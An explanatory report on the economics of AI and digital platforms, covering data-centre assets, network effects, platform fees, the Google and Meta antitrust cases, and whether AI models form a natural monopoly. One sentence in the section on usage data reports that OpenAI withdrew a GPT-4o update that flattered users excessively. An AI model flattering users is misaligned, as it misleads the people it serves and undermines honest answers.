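AI's finances make a similar outcome plausible. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon earn large profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors' money. If investors withdrew, the developers would run short of money first, and their wealthiest suppliers would be natural buyers. The suppliers are also at risk because they have begun to borrow heavily. AEI cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the large cloud companies and their joint ventures would issue $250 billion to $300 billion of debt in 2026.

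Larger owners would not automatically be able to raise prices. Transit prices kept falling after the surviving carriers bought their bankrupt rivals' fibre. Four strong cloud companies bidding for failed data centres might compete just as hard afterwards. Wheeler's warning is more convincing for a purchase that removes an independent developer, such as Google buying Anthropic and ending its competition with Gemini. American merger law can permit an otherwise unlawful purchase when the target is about to fail and has no less harmful buyer. By the time a developer is nearly bankrupt, regulators may have few alternatives to allowing the purchase.

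Earlier building booms often left useful assets, as Kedrosky (2026) observes in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, but AI would leave a smaller share of its original investment in lasting assets. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost. If $75 of every $100 goes to equipment, only $25 goes to the building, cooling and power connection, which can serve several generations of chips.

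That smaller part can still be very valuable. In Carnegie's financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Nvidia's Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt site could earn close to $50 billion a year, so opening a quarter earlier might bring in over $10 billion. Nvidia has an interest in a high estimate, and a bust would reduce those earnings, but a new buyer of the site would still avoid the wait for construction and a grid connection. Lenders already treat the buildings as long-lived. OpenAI's leases at one planned American campus, for example, run for 20 years.

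A buyer who wants to compete with the cloud companies still has to outbid them for the site. Open-weight models avoid that problem, because downloaded copies would remain usable if the developer went bankrupt. Kshirsagar suggests that these models could be the useful assets left after an AI bust. A small company could run one on old H100s in a building with spare power. However, the model would gradually become outdated, and somebody would have to pay for a replacement.

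## Network effects, switching costs and the concentration of platforms

The largest platforms owe much of their size to network effects and switching costs. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A rival to Facebook can write similar software for far less than a rival to a cable company must spend digging up the same streets, but few people will use it until their friends do. Switching costs are the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier.

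### Direct, indirect and data-driven effects

A direct network effect comes from contact between users. Each new member of a messaging app gives every existing member one more person to write to. An indirect effect works between two groups. Amazon's many sellers attract shoppers, who in turn attract more sellers. A data-driven effect arises when a company improves its product using records of what people do. If most people who type a certain query skip the first two results and click the third, a search engine can move that result up for the next person.

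Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, showed that a worse product can win if everyone expects it to, because people join the network they expect others to join. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility with smaller ones, even when society would gain from it. UUNET's refusal to exchange traffic with small networks fits this finding.

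*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) studies how a platform divides its charges between two groups of users. A platform often earns more by charging little or nothing to the group that attracts the other. Diners, for instance, usually book a table online for free, while the restaurant pays. A high fee on one side is therefore not enough to show that the platform earns a rent, because part of the fee may cover the cost of serving the other side.

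The side of a platform that pays, such as app developers, can still face high fees even when platforms compete hard for users. Most people carry one phone, while app developers write for both iPhones and Android phones. Apple and Google compete for phone buyers, but each is then the main route to its own users, much as an internet provider is the only route to its subscribers.

### How a market tips

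Suppose a town of 1,000 people has two free messaging services, A and B. Everyone values a service at one cent a month for each person on it, so a service with the whole town on it offers $10 of contact. People also have their own tastes, spread evenly from those who prefer A by T dollars a month to those who prefer B by T dollars. If A has a share n of the town this month, its share next month is

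n′ = 1/2 + 10(2n − 1)/(2T)

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. In both columns below, A starts with 60%.

| Month | A's share if T is $5 | A's share if T is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 51.3% |

When T is $5, A's lead attracts people who slightly prefer B, which increases the lead and attracts people who prefer B more strongly. The market has tipped by the third month. When T is $20, enough people care about the differences to keep both services going. In this model, the market tips whenever contact with the whole town is worth more than the strongest preference for one service over the other.

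Suppose a newcomer, C, offers features worth $3 a month more than A's. Ignoring differences in taste, anyone who moves alone gives up $10 of contact for $3 of features, so nobody moves, although all 1,000 would be better off if they moved together. A can start charging almost $7 a month without losing anyone. If leaving also means losing old photos worth $2 a month, the limit rises to $9.

Multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once, can undo this. If people value the trouble of running a second app at only $1 a month, they will keep A and add C for its $3 of features. Once most of the town has both, people lose very little by dropping A, and A can no longer charge $7. Compatibility has a similar effect. Customers of one phone company can call customers of another, so no company can charge for access to everyone with a phone.

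### MySpace and TikTok

The social network MySpace lost its market to Facebook, although this model implies that a market that has tipped stays tipped. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook had started at one university and spread campus by campus. Students wanted contact with their classmates rather than with all of MySpace's members, so Facebook needed only a few hundred people on a campus to be the better network there. Accounts on both sites were free, and many people kept both for a while.

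TikTok shows people videos by strangers, chosen based on what each person has watched before, so a newcomer with no friends on the app gets nearly the full product. Creators can post the same video on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use both cases to argue that network effects need not produce a lasting monopoly when switching is easy and products differ.

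MySpace and TikTok are weaker evidence about whether a mature network can be displaced. MySpace fell while most people had yet to join any social network, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly spent about $1 billion on advertising in 2018. TikTok took people's time by offering them a different service, and nobody has displaced Facebook as a place to keep up with a wide circle of acquaintances.

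### What Amazon and Apple charge

Amazon's fees, which Wu describes rising to more than half of a seller's revenue by 2023, are the best-known evidence that a platform charges sellers more once they depend on it. On a $100 sale that year, a typical seller might have paid a $15 commission, $25 for storage and delivery, and $12 for advertising. The commission had barely changed in a decade, so much of the increase came from sellers buying more services. Storage and delivery cost Amazon money to provide, and a seller who did without them would have had to pay another carrier. But many sellers felt they had little choice but to buy these services from Amazon, because products qualify more easily for its Prime badge when Amazon delivers them.

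Advertising is a more likely source of rent. Amazon's advertising revenue was $37.7 billion in 2022, and Washington Monthly reports that sellers paid more than $56 billion in 2024 to make their products visible. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly points out that in the last quarter of 2023, Amazon's advertising revenue grew 27% and seller fees 20%, but online sales grew only 9%. The online sales figure covers only goods that Amazon sells itself, so the gap partly reflects a shift towards independent sellers.

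Apple has charged a 30% commission since the App Store opened in 2008, rather than starting with a low rate and then raising it. It later halved the rate for small developers but kept it at 30% for large ones, even as the store grew enormously and the cost of running it per sale presumably fell.

Apple's response to a court order is better evidence of its power. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, won the order, which let developers direct American customers to their own websites to pay. Apple then charged 27% on those purchases, so developers saved little or nothing after paying a card processor. In April 2025 a judge held Apple in contempt and barred the charge. The dispute has reached the Supreme Court, which will hear it in January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026).

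A platform can take a large share of each transaction even when its users can easily use rivals too (multihoming). Washington Monthly puts Uber's share of fares at 40% to 70%, although riders and drivers can keep Lyft's app on the same phone. Some of Uber's share pays for insurance.

### Attention rents

Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argue in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that customers' attention is one of Amazon's most valuable assets, and that the company can charge sellers for it because it controls the order of search results. Antitrust lawyers often reply that shoppers will scroll down or go elsewhere if the top results get worse, but this assumes that shoppers notice the change.

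The bicycle shop from earlier might sell 100 brake sets a week through Amazon, at a profit of $10 each, because good reviews put it at the top of the page. If Amazon then places four advertisements above it and its sales fall to 30, the shop would pay up to $700 a week to return to the top and sell the same 100 sets as before. Shoppers may buy no more brakes in total, but Amazon collects up to $700 a week. The top of the page is scarce, like Ricardo's best land, but Amazon, unlike a landlord, chooses how much of the page sellers can reach without paying.

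O'Reilly cites one count in which only four of the first 20 products in an Amazon search are organic results, which nobody paid to place. *Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of more than 2,000 Amazon searches and the three most-clicked products in each. Prominence strongly predicted clicks. Among the top five results, of which four were typically advertisements, neither a higher price nor lower relevance made a significant difference to clicks. The most-clicked advertised products cost 17% more than the most-clicked organic ones and ranked about a third lower by Amazon's measure of relevance.

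The study measured clicks, and a shopper may click on an advertisement and then buy something else. More expensive products may also be better in ways the ranking misses, and advertising gives a new seller with no reviews a chance to be seen. Even so, shoppers who behave like this will not put the pressure on Amazon that the click-away argument requires. They may also misunderstand the search results. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) reported a survey in which only 17% of American adults expected the first unpaid result to be one of Amazon's own brands. Half expected it to be the cheapest, best-rated or best-selling product.

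O'Reilly also predicts when extraction begins, which Wu's account does not. In his view, a company earns "rising tide" rents while its market is growing and everyone gains, then turns to "robber baron" rents when growth slows but investors still expect rising profits. The share of American adults online rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then levelled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014. Google fits the prediction, since its advertisements began crowding out organic results around 2011. Amazon fits less well because it began pushing into advertising around 2016, when online shopping was still under a tenth of American retail sales and growing quickly.

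### Platform decay and free services

The writer Cory Doctorow calls the same process "enshittification". In his account, a platform is first good to its users, then worsens their service to benefit its business customers, and finally squeezes the business customers too. *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (Doctorow, 2023) connects the idea to the research on Amazon. He thinks platforms decay when the usual restraints on them weaken: competitors, regulators, tools such as ad blockers, and employees who refuse to make the product worse. A platform with strong restraints could therefore stay good indefinitely.

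Defenders of the platforms reply that most users pay nothing and gain a great deal. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without various services for a year. The median answer in 2017 was $17,530 for search engines and $322 for social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but even a tenth of the search figure would far exceed what Google earns from a typical user.

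Network effects complicate estimates of how much users benefit from platforms. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Part of the apparent benefit of using TikTok was therefore avoiding being left out. This problem hardly applies to search, where the case that users benefit is much stronger. But even when users benefit greatly, platforms can still collect rents from sellers and advertisers, who pass some of the cost on in their prices.

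### United States v. Google

People can change search engines in seconds, and a search engine doesn't connect its users with one another. Yet Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising.

The case centred on Google's payments to browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. The payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. About half of American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts.

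The judge found that the contracts reinforced a data-driven network effect. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. It used 13 months of user data to train one of the signals that rank results, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Better results brought in more users and advertisers, and the advertising revenue helped pay for the next default-search contracts.

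Suppose 1,000 searches in Apple's browser earn Google $100, and Google gives Apple $36 of that, the percentage revealed at the trial. A rival with less data and fewer advertisers might earn $30 from the same searches, so it would lose the contract even if it gave Apple everything. The bidding resembles Tullock's contest, except that most of the money goes to Apple and others rather than being used up. Apple was therefore collecting part of Google's monopoly profit, and the judge found that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

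Google replies that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the best search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. This claim has some support, since many Firefox users switched back to Google after Mozilla made Yahoo the default in 2014. But the judge found that Google raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering competitors' prices. A better product can justify a higher price, but a company with close competitors can rarely ignore their prices when setting its own.

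A field experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, helps to separate the explanations. Asking Google users to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about one percentage point, so the effort of switching was not what kept them on Google. But a third of the users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks chose to keep it, and many of those whose default the researchers changed never changed it back. Google's position therefore depended partly on users' inattention and on their low opinion of Bing, which they had hardly used.

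The remedies Mehta announced in September 2025 ban exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for defaults, as long as its partners can change them every year. Google must give qualified competitors some of its search and user data, and supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, Google's browser. He also rejected a ban on payments for defaults because it might harm the companies that receive them, though he accepted that Google could still outbid everyone.

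Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict. The Justice Department and the states are asking for a ban on payments but no longer for a sale of Chrome. The legal news service Law360 reports in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

Google dominated search for more than a decade even though users could switch for free, which is strong evidence against the view that low switching costs are enough to prevent lasting dominance. Judge Amit Mehta thought generative AI was the most likely threat to Google's position. If AI displaced Google, it would be an example of what Schumpeter called creative destruction.

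### FTC v. Meta

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies in the US, sued Facebook's owner, now called Meta. It argued that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as personal social networking, meaning apps for sharing with friends and family. That market included Snapchat, Meta's main competitor in it, but not TikTok or YouTube.

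Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He held that the agency had to prove Meta currently had a monopoly, whatever had been true when Meta bought Instagram. By the time of the ruling, people used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos by strangers, as they used TikTok and YouTube. When one app was unavailable, they moved to the others. After India banned TikTok in 2020, for example, use of Meta's apps there increased. The FTC could not show that Meta dominated a market that included TikTok.

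MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC is asking an appeals court to reinstate its case. Meta has told the court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These low shares show that contact between friends now accounts for little of what Meta sells to advertisers. They don't prove that people have a good alternative for keeping in touch with friends, because Meta chose what to put in those feeds.

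The ruling is good evidence that Meta's network of contacts did not protect it from a different kind of product, but weaker evidence that Meta earns no rent. Meta's operating margin was about 42% in 2024, and several firms can compete for viewers while each charges advertisers well above cost. The case took five years, during which TikTok changed the market the FTC had described. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three American attempts to break up large technology companies, all unsuccessful so far, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

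### Which mechanisms AI has

The table compares a chatbot that people use directly with a model API that businesses build into their own software.

| Mechanism | Chatbot | Model API |
|---|---|---|
| Contact networks | Barely | No |
| Two-sided markets | Beginning | No |
| Usage data | Some, with diminishing returns | Little |
| Stored personal context | Yes, partly portable | Little |
| Integration with work tools | Yes | Yes |

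**Contact networks.** Most people use ChatGPT alone and lose nothing if a friend prefers Claude, although OpenAI added group chats in November 2025. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Goldstein and Salib. By that summer, Anthropic reportedly had higher revenue than OpenAI despite a much smaller consumer audience. A social network with so many fewer users than its rival would have struggled to earn more revenue.

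**Two-sided markets.** OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025 and began testing advertisements in early 2026. More users will attract more advertisers and app makers, as on earlier platforms. The reverse effect is still weak, because few people choose a chatbot for its apps, and companies such as Spotify and Expedia can offer their apps on several chatbots. A developer that sells access to its own model through an API serves one group of customers, although a cloud company's catalogue of models brings together two groups, model developers and the businesses that use their models.

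**Usage data.** Goldstein and Salib argue that more user data brings diminishing returns and can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, which it blamed partly on training with user feedback. But developers still want the data. In 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Business API contracts usually prohibit such training.

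**Stored personal context.** Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a person's past conversations, so someone who leaves has to explain their work, family and preferences again. Anthropic added a similar memory to Claude that year and let users import memories from other chatbots and export Claude's. Users can therefore move a list of facts fairly easily, but a new chatbot won't use years of their old conversations as well as the previous one did. API customers normally keep their users' histories in their own databases and can send them to any model.

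A chatbot connected to a company's email, files and code is harder to replace than one used on its own. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections, makes switching easier. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Microsoft began offering Claude in its Office assistant the same year, so customers could change models without changing assistants.

Surveys of businesses that use AI models give mixed evidence on switching costs. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. A company may stay because it is satisfied, but executives told Andreessen Horowitz that agents were making it harder to leave. They had spent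 months adjusting instructions to suit one model, and in a task with many steps, a different model's answer at one step could disrupt all the later steps.

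## Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

A market can end up with one supplier even if its customers switch easily. This happens when entry costs so much that the market's revenue can cover the cost for only one supplier, as on a street with a single broadband line. Some scholars think the cost of training is moving AI models toward this outcome, while others think a leading model is too easy to imitate for one supplier to keep the market to itself.

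### Training costs, data and talent

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but answering one more query takes little, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as a developer serves more customers. Narechania made this argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, a 2022 law review article that predates ChatGPT. Narechania concluded, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Salib, that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive", meaning that one firm can supply them more cheaply than several can. Narechania also predicted that the first application in a market would collect fresh data from its customers before any competitor could.

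Narechania conceded that developing software costs little compared with building a power station and an electricity grid, so duplicating the investment wastes much less. Training costs have risen sharply since then. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for the leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If that trend continued, a leading model would cost about $350 billion in 2030. They expect growth to slow as training takes up more of the economy, but warn that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is falling quickly.

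A newcomer needs data and experienced researchers as well as chips. High-quality public text is running out, which makes private data more valuable. Researchers want plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, the savings from making several products together. The same model can copy-edit an essay, plan a holiday and check computer code. A developer that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers, while OpenAI can spread its costs over every use.

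In 2024 three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, made deals that moved their leaders and many of their staff to larger companies. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think these developers had realised how few firms the market could support. In the 2025 version of their paper, published in *Economic Policy*, they describe natural monopoly as one possible result of the economies of scale and scope.

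### Price wars and shake-outs

The same paper found fierce competition. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose between two answers to the same request. Based on the scores, people would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

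AI models could still be a natural monopoly despite price competition close to Bertrand competition, because firms that cannot recover their training costs may eventually leave the market. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early 2000s, when many digital platforms lost money for years until a shake-out left one or a few survivors, which then earned monopoly rents. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to own a survivor.

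Low prices are consistent with either monopoly or competition, so the amount a new competitor has to spend and whether customers treat the models as interchangeable are better evidence.

### Training costs compared with the market

Goldstein and Salib argue that high fixed costs and low marginal costs are not enough to create a natural monopoly. They imagine a factory that makes ping-pong balls cheaply until it reaches capacity, after which a second firm may be able to build the next factory for less than the first could. This example fits data centres better than models. When OpenAI runs short of chips, it can rent more and copy the same weights onto them, whereas a new rival must train a model first. If customers wanted identical models, one developer could always supply them more cheaply than two, so AI models probably meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly.

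As with long-distance fibre, the practical importance of duplicated costs depends on their size relative to the market. Four developers that each spend $1 billion on training in a market worth $100 billion a year duplicate $3 billion, or 3% of revenue. Customers might gladly pay that for a choice of models. Goldstein and Salib use similar proportions: perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion for inference, against more than $10 billion in revenue.

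Those figures are rough. The $1 billion is speculation by others, and the $5 billion comes from a 2024 report that put training and inference together at up to $7 billion. Korinek and Vipra also point out that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, more than half its reported revenue run rate. Part of that spending is on inference, which grows with sales, but the fixed part, including research, could still be much more than 3% of revenue.

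### The cost of following

Whether AI models are a natural monopoly may depend more on the cost of catching up with the leading developer than on the cost of leading. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Performance also improves slowly with added computing power. In a 2020 study of scaling that Goldstein and Salib cite, a model's prediction error was proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so a developer using a tenth as much computing power would have about 12% more error.

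Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they say was better than GPT-4. It came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, not "just a year" later as they write. By their own figures of about $5 million and over $100 million, it cost about a twentieth as much to train as GPT-4, rather than the tenth they state. At the trend rate of halving every eight months, the cost would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. The $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's published method without paying for the research.

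They also date OpenAI's o3 model to January 2025 and compare its price of $10 per million input tokens with GPT-5's price of $1.25 that August. But OpenAI released o3 in April and had cut its price to $2 by June, so the eightfold fall took four months, and most of it came before GPT-5, the better model, was released.

The table combines the threefold annual growth in leading developers' training costs with the eight-month halving in the cost of matching a given model. A follower t months behind then pays 3.09^(−t/12) × 2^(−t/8) of what the leader spends now.

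| Months behind the leader | Share of the leader's current training cost | Cost if the leader spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | $3.4 billion |
| 12 | 11% | $1.1 billion |
| 18 | 4% | $0.4 billion |
| 24 | 1.3% | $0.1 billion |

The calculation assumes that the follower is as skilled as the leader and gets no help from the leader's models. Many companies can afford to train a model 18 months behind the leader's, but staying six months behind a developer that spends $10 billion costs over $3 billion, which few can afford.

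### Learning without users' data

Goldstein and Salib also think that user data matters less than it used to. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are easy to check. Progress then depends on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments to train the model in, and a newcomer with no customers can hire them.

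Korinek and Vipra agree that data from users is not the main source of improvement, though they think it helps. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* relays a theory in which this data-driven network effect, called the "data flywheel", plays a larger role. The importance of user data may also change as developers apply reinforcement learning to work that a computer cannot easily check. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands, but they doubt that the amount of data would be the scarce input even then.

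User data already matters in some narrower products. Cursor said in 2025 that it kept retraining its code-completion model on which suggestions programmers accepted. That advantage belonged to the owner of the application, not the developer of a foundation model. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the data argument for natural monopoly, but it adds to the fixed cost because good practice environments are expensive.

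### Sutton's race

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why some markets have only a few large firms however much they grow. In a simple version of his analysis, customers spend a fixed total S on a product, and N identical firms each decide how much to produce. A firm that makes q units at a cost of c each, while the others make Y, earns Sq/(q + Y) − cq. This is the same problem as Tullock's contest, with S as the prize and production costs as the amount each rival spends to win it. Each firm therefore earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. Firms enter until that income no longer covers F, which gives

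N = √(S/F)

rounded down to a whole number. The price is N/(N − 1) times marginal cost.

| Total spending | Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Price divided by marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 | 1.11 |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 | 1.5 |
| $400 billion | $10 billion | 6 | 1.2 |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | 3 | 1.5 |

If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays at $10 billion, three more firms can enter and the price falls. But developers choose how much to spend on training. If each spends four times as much to attract customers in the larger market, the market still supports only three firms. Sutton found this pattern in the food and drink industries. Large countries could support many sellers of a plain product such as salt, but in industries that relied on advertising, a few firms dominated even the largest markets because they advertised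 more as the market grew.

In the second row, each of the three firms earns $11.1 billion before its fixed cost and keeps $1.1 billion after it. A fourth firm would reduce each firm's income to $6.25 billion, so all four would lose money. Most of the margin is a quasi-rent that pays for training. The remaining $1.1 billion is a rent that lasts because another firm could not enter profitably.

This is an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, and its cause differs from that of a natural monopoly. Digging a trench along a street costs the same whether or not a rival is digging one. By contrast, a developer spends $10 billion on training instead of $1 billion partly because its rivals would otherwise take its customers. Competition therefore raises the cost, and a developer with no rivals left would have less reason to spend so much.

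The result depends on customers seeing differences between the models. If they treated the models as identical and firms competed only on price, as in Bertrand competition, a second firm could never recover its fixed cost and only one would survive. Sutton's mechanism also requires that better quality come mainly from fixed spending. But a developer can improve an answer by using more computing power for each request, which is a variable cost, and a follower can do the same.

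Recent figures look more like Sutton's race than a natural monopoly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts the model developers on OpenRouter. The number of open-weight developers had grown rapidly to 75 by December 2025, but the number of closed-model developers had stayed at 10 since April.

According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic's share of company spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% between 2023 and 2025 and Google's rose from 7% to 21%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Some of these figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. If the figures are accurate, the three developers' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, and Anthropic replaced OpenAI as the leader.

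A regulator that allowed only one developer and capped its price would save duplicated training costs but end the competition to build better models. Goldstein and Salib object that the government would have to judge which research was worth funding, and even leading experts disagree about what will work. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to need new products but can still profit from them. On this view, a market with a few leading developers that earn high profits for a short time may be close to ideal.

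### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an OpenAI model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

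The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring its price down. If so, the rent from any single capability would be short-lived.

A monopolist will usually cut its price when its costs fall, so a falling price does not prove that competitors caused it. Both models in the science example came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers are also making each level of performance cheaper.

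The estimated fall in prices depends on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, close to the rate implied by the OECD's index. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the quality-adjusted estimate by an amount two-thirds as large as the fall.

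Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason before answering use more tokens. The quality of the work may have improved, however.

Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. The rates differ because at least ten companies offered each of 14 open-weight models, while the developer of a closed model controls who sells it. Customers who want a cheaper closed model usually have to switch to a newer one.

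### What customers do when a new model arrives

If customers saw models as interchangeable, a better one at a similar price would take sales from all its rivals. Fradkin (2025) looked for this effect in *Demand for LLMs*, using daily OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell sharply, but use of competing models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly without visibly reducing use of the rivals Fradkin tracked.

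Claude 3.7 stayed popular even though it cost more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60%, against 73%). Customers may have valued something the test didn't measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude. In either case, several developers could charge more than marginal cost without having the best model.

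The study compares use before and after each release, so other events could have affected the results. OpenRouter's daily revenue more than doubled during the period, and new customers could have hidden the departure of old ones. The first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free, with a limit on how much each customer could use.

Demirer and colleagues tracked model use on OpenRouter through the rest of 2025 and found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. No model led for every kind of work. These findings suggest that the market is not settling on one supplier.

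Customers depend on a single model more than the turnover suggests. Demirer and colleagues also had company-level data from Microsoft Azure, where the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90% of their use. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure then, so a firm could use several models and still have one supplier. Fradkin found that four popular applications each used a mix of models, but that may reflect differences among the applications' own users.

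Demirer and colleagues used daily price changes by companies selling the same model to estimate how demand responds to price. A 1% price rise reduced a seller's volume by only slightly more than 1%. By the Lerner formula, this implies that nearly the whole price is margin, which is implausible for companies selling identical open-weight models. Customers probably take more than a day to react, so the estimate is weak evidence about lasting market power.

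OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and expects companies that have built and tested software around a model to switch more slowly. If many OpenRouter customers stayed with Claude when a cheaper rival arrived, larger companies may be even less likely to leave.

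### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what the developers of closed models can charge. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. Goldstein and Salib put the lag of the best open models overall, which need larger machines, at about six months. In a sample of 152 models, Demirer and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model cost 87% less than a closed one with similar test scores.

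Most customers nevertheless paid for closed models in 2025. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, but processed only 20% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues put the open share at about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December, after a popular coding model from xAI drew customers back to closed models. The investor Tunguz gives 69% in a 2026 snapshot.

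A large share of tokens can bring in little money. If open-weight models still cost 87% less than closed ones, their 69% of tokens would account for only about 23% of spending.

Customers can have good reason to pay much more for a slightly more reliable model. Suppose an error in a contract costs a law firm $50 to fix. A closed model costs 50 cents per contract to use and makes an error in 5% of contracts, while an open one costs 6.5 cents and makes an error in 10%. Including the cost of fixing errors, the closed model costs $3 per contract and the open one about $5.07. The closed model's developer could charge up to about $2.56 per contract before the firm would do better to switch.

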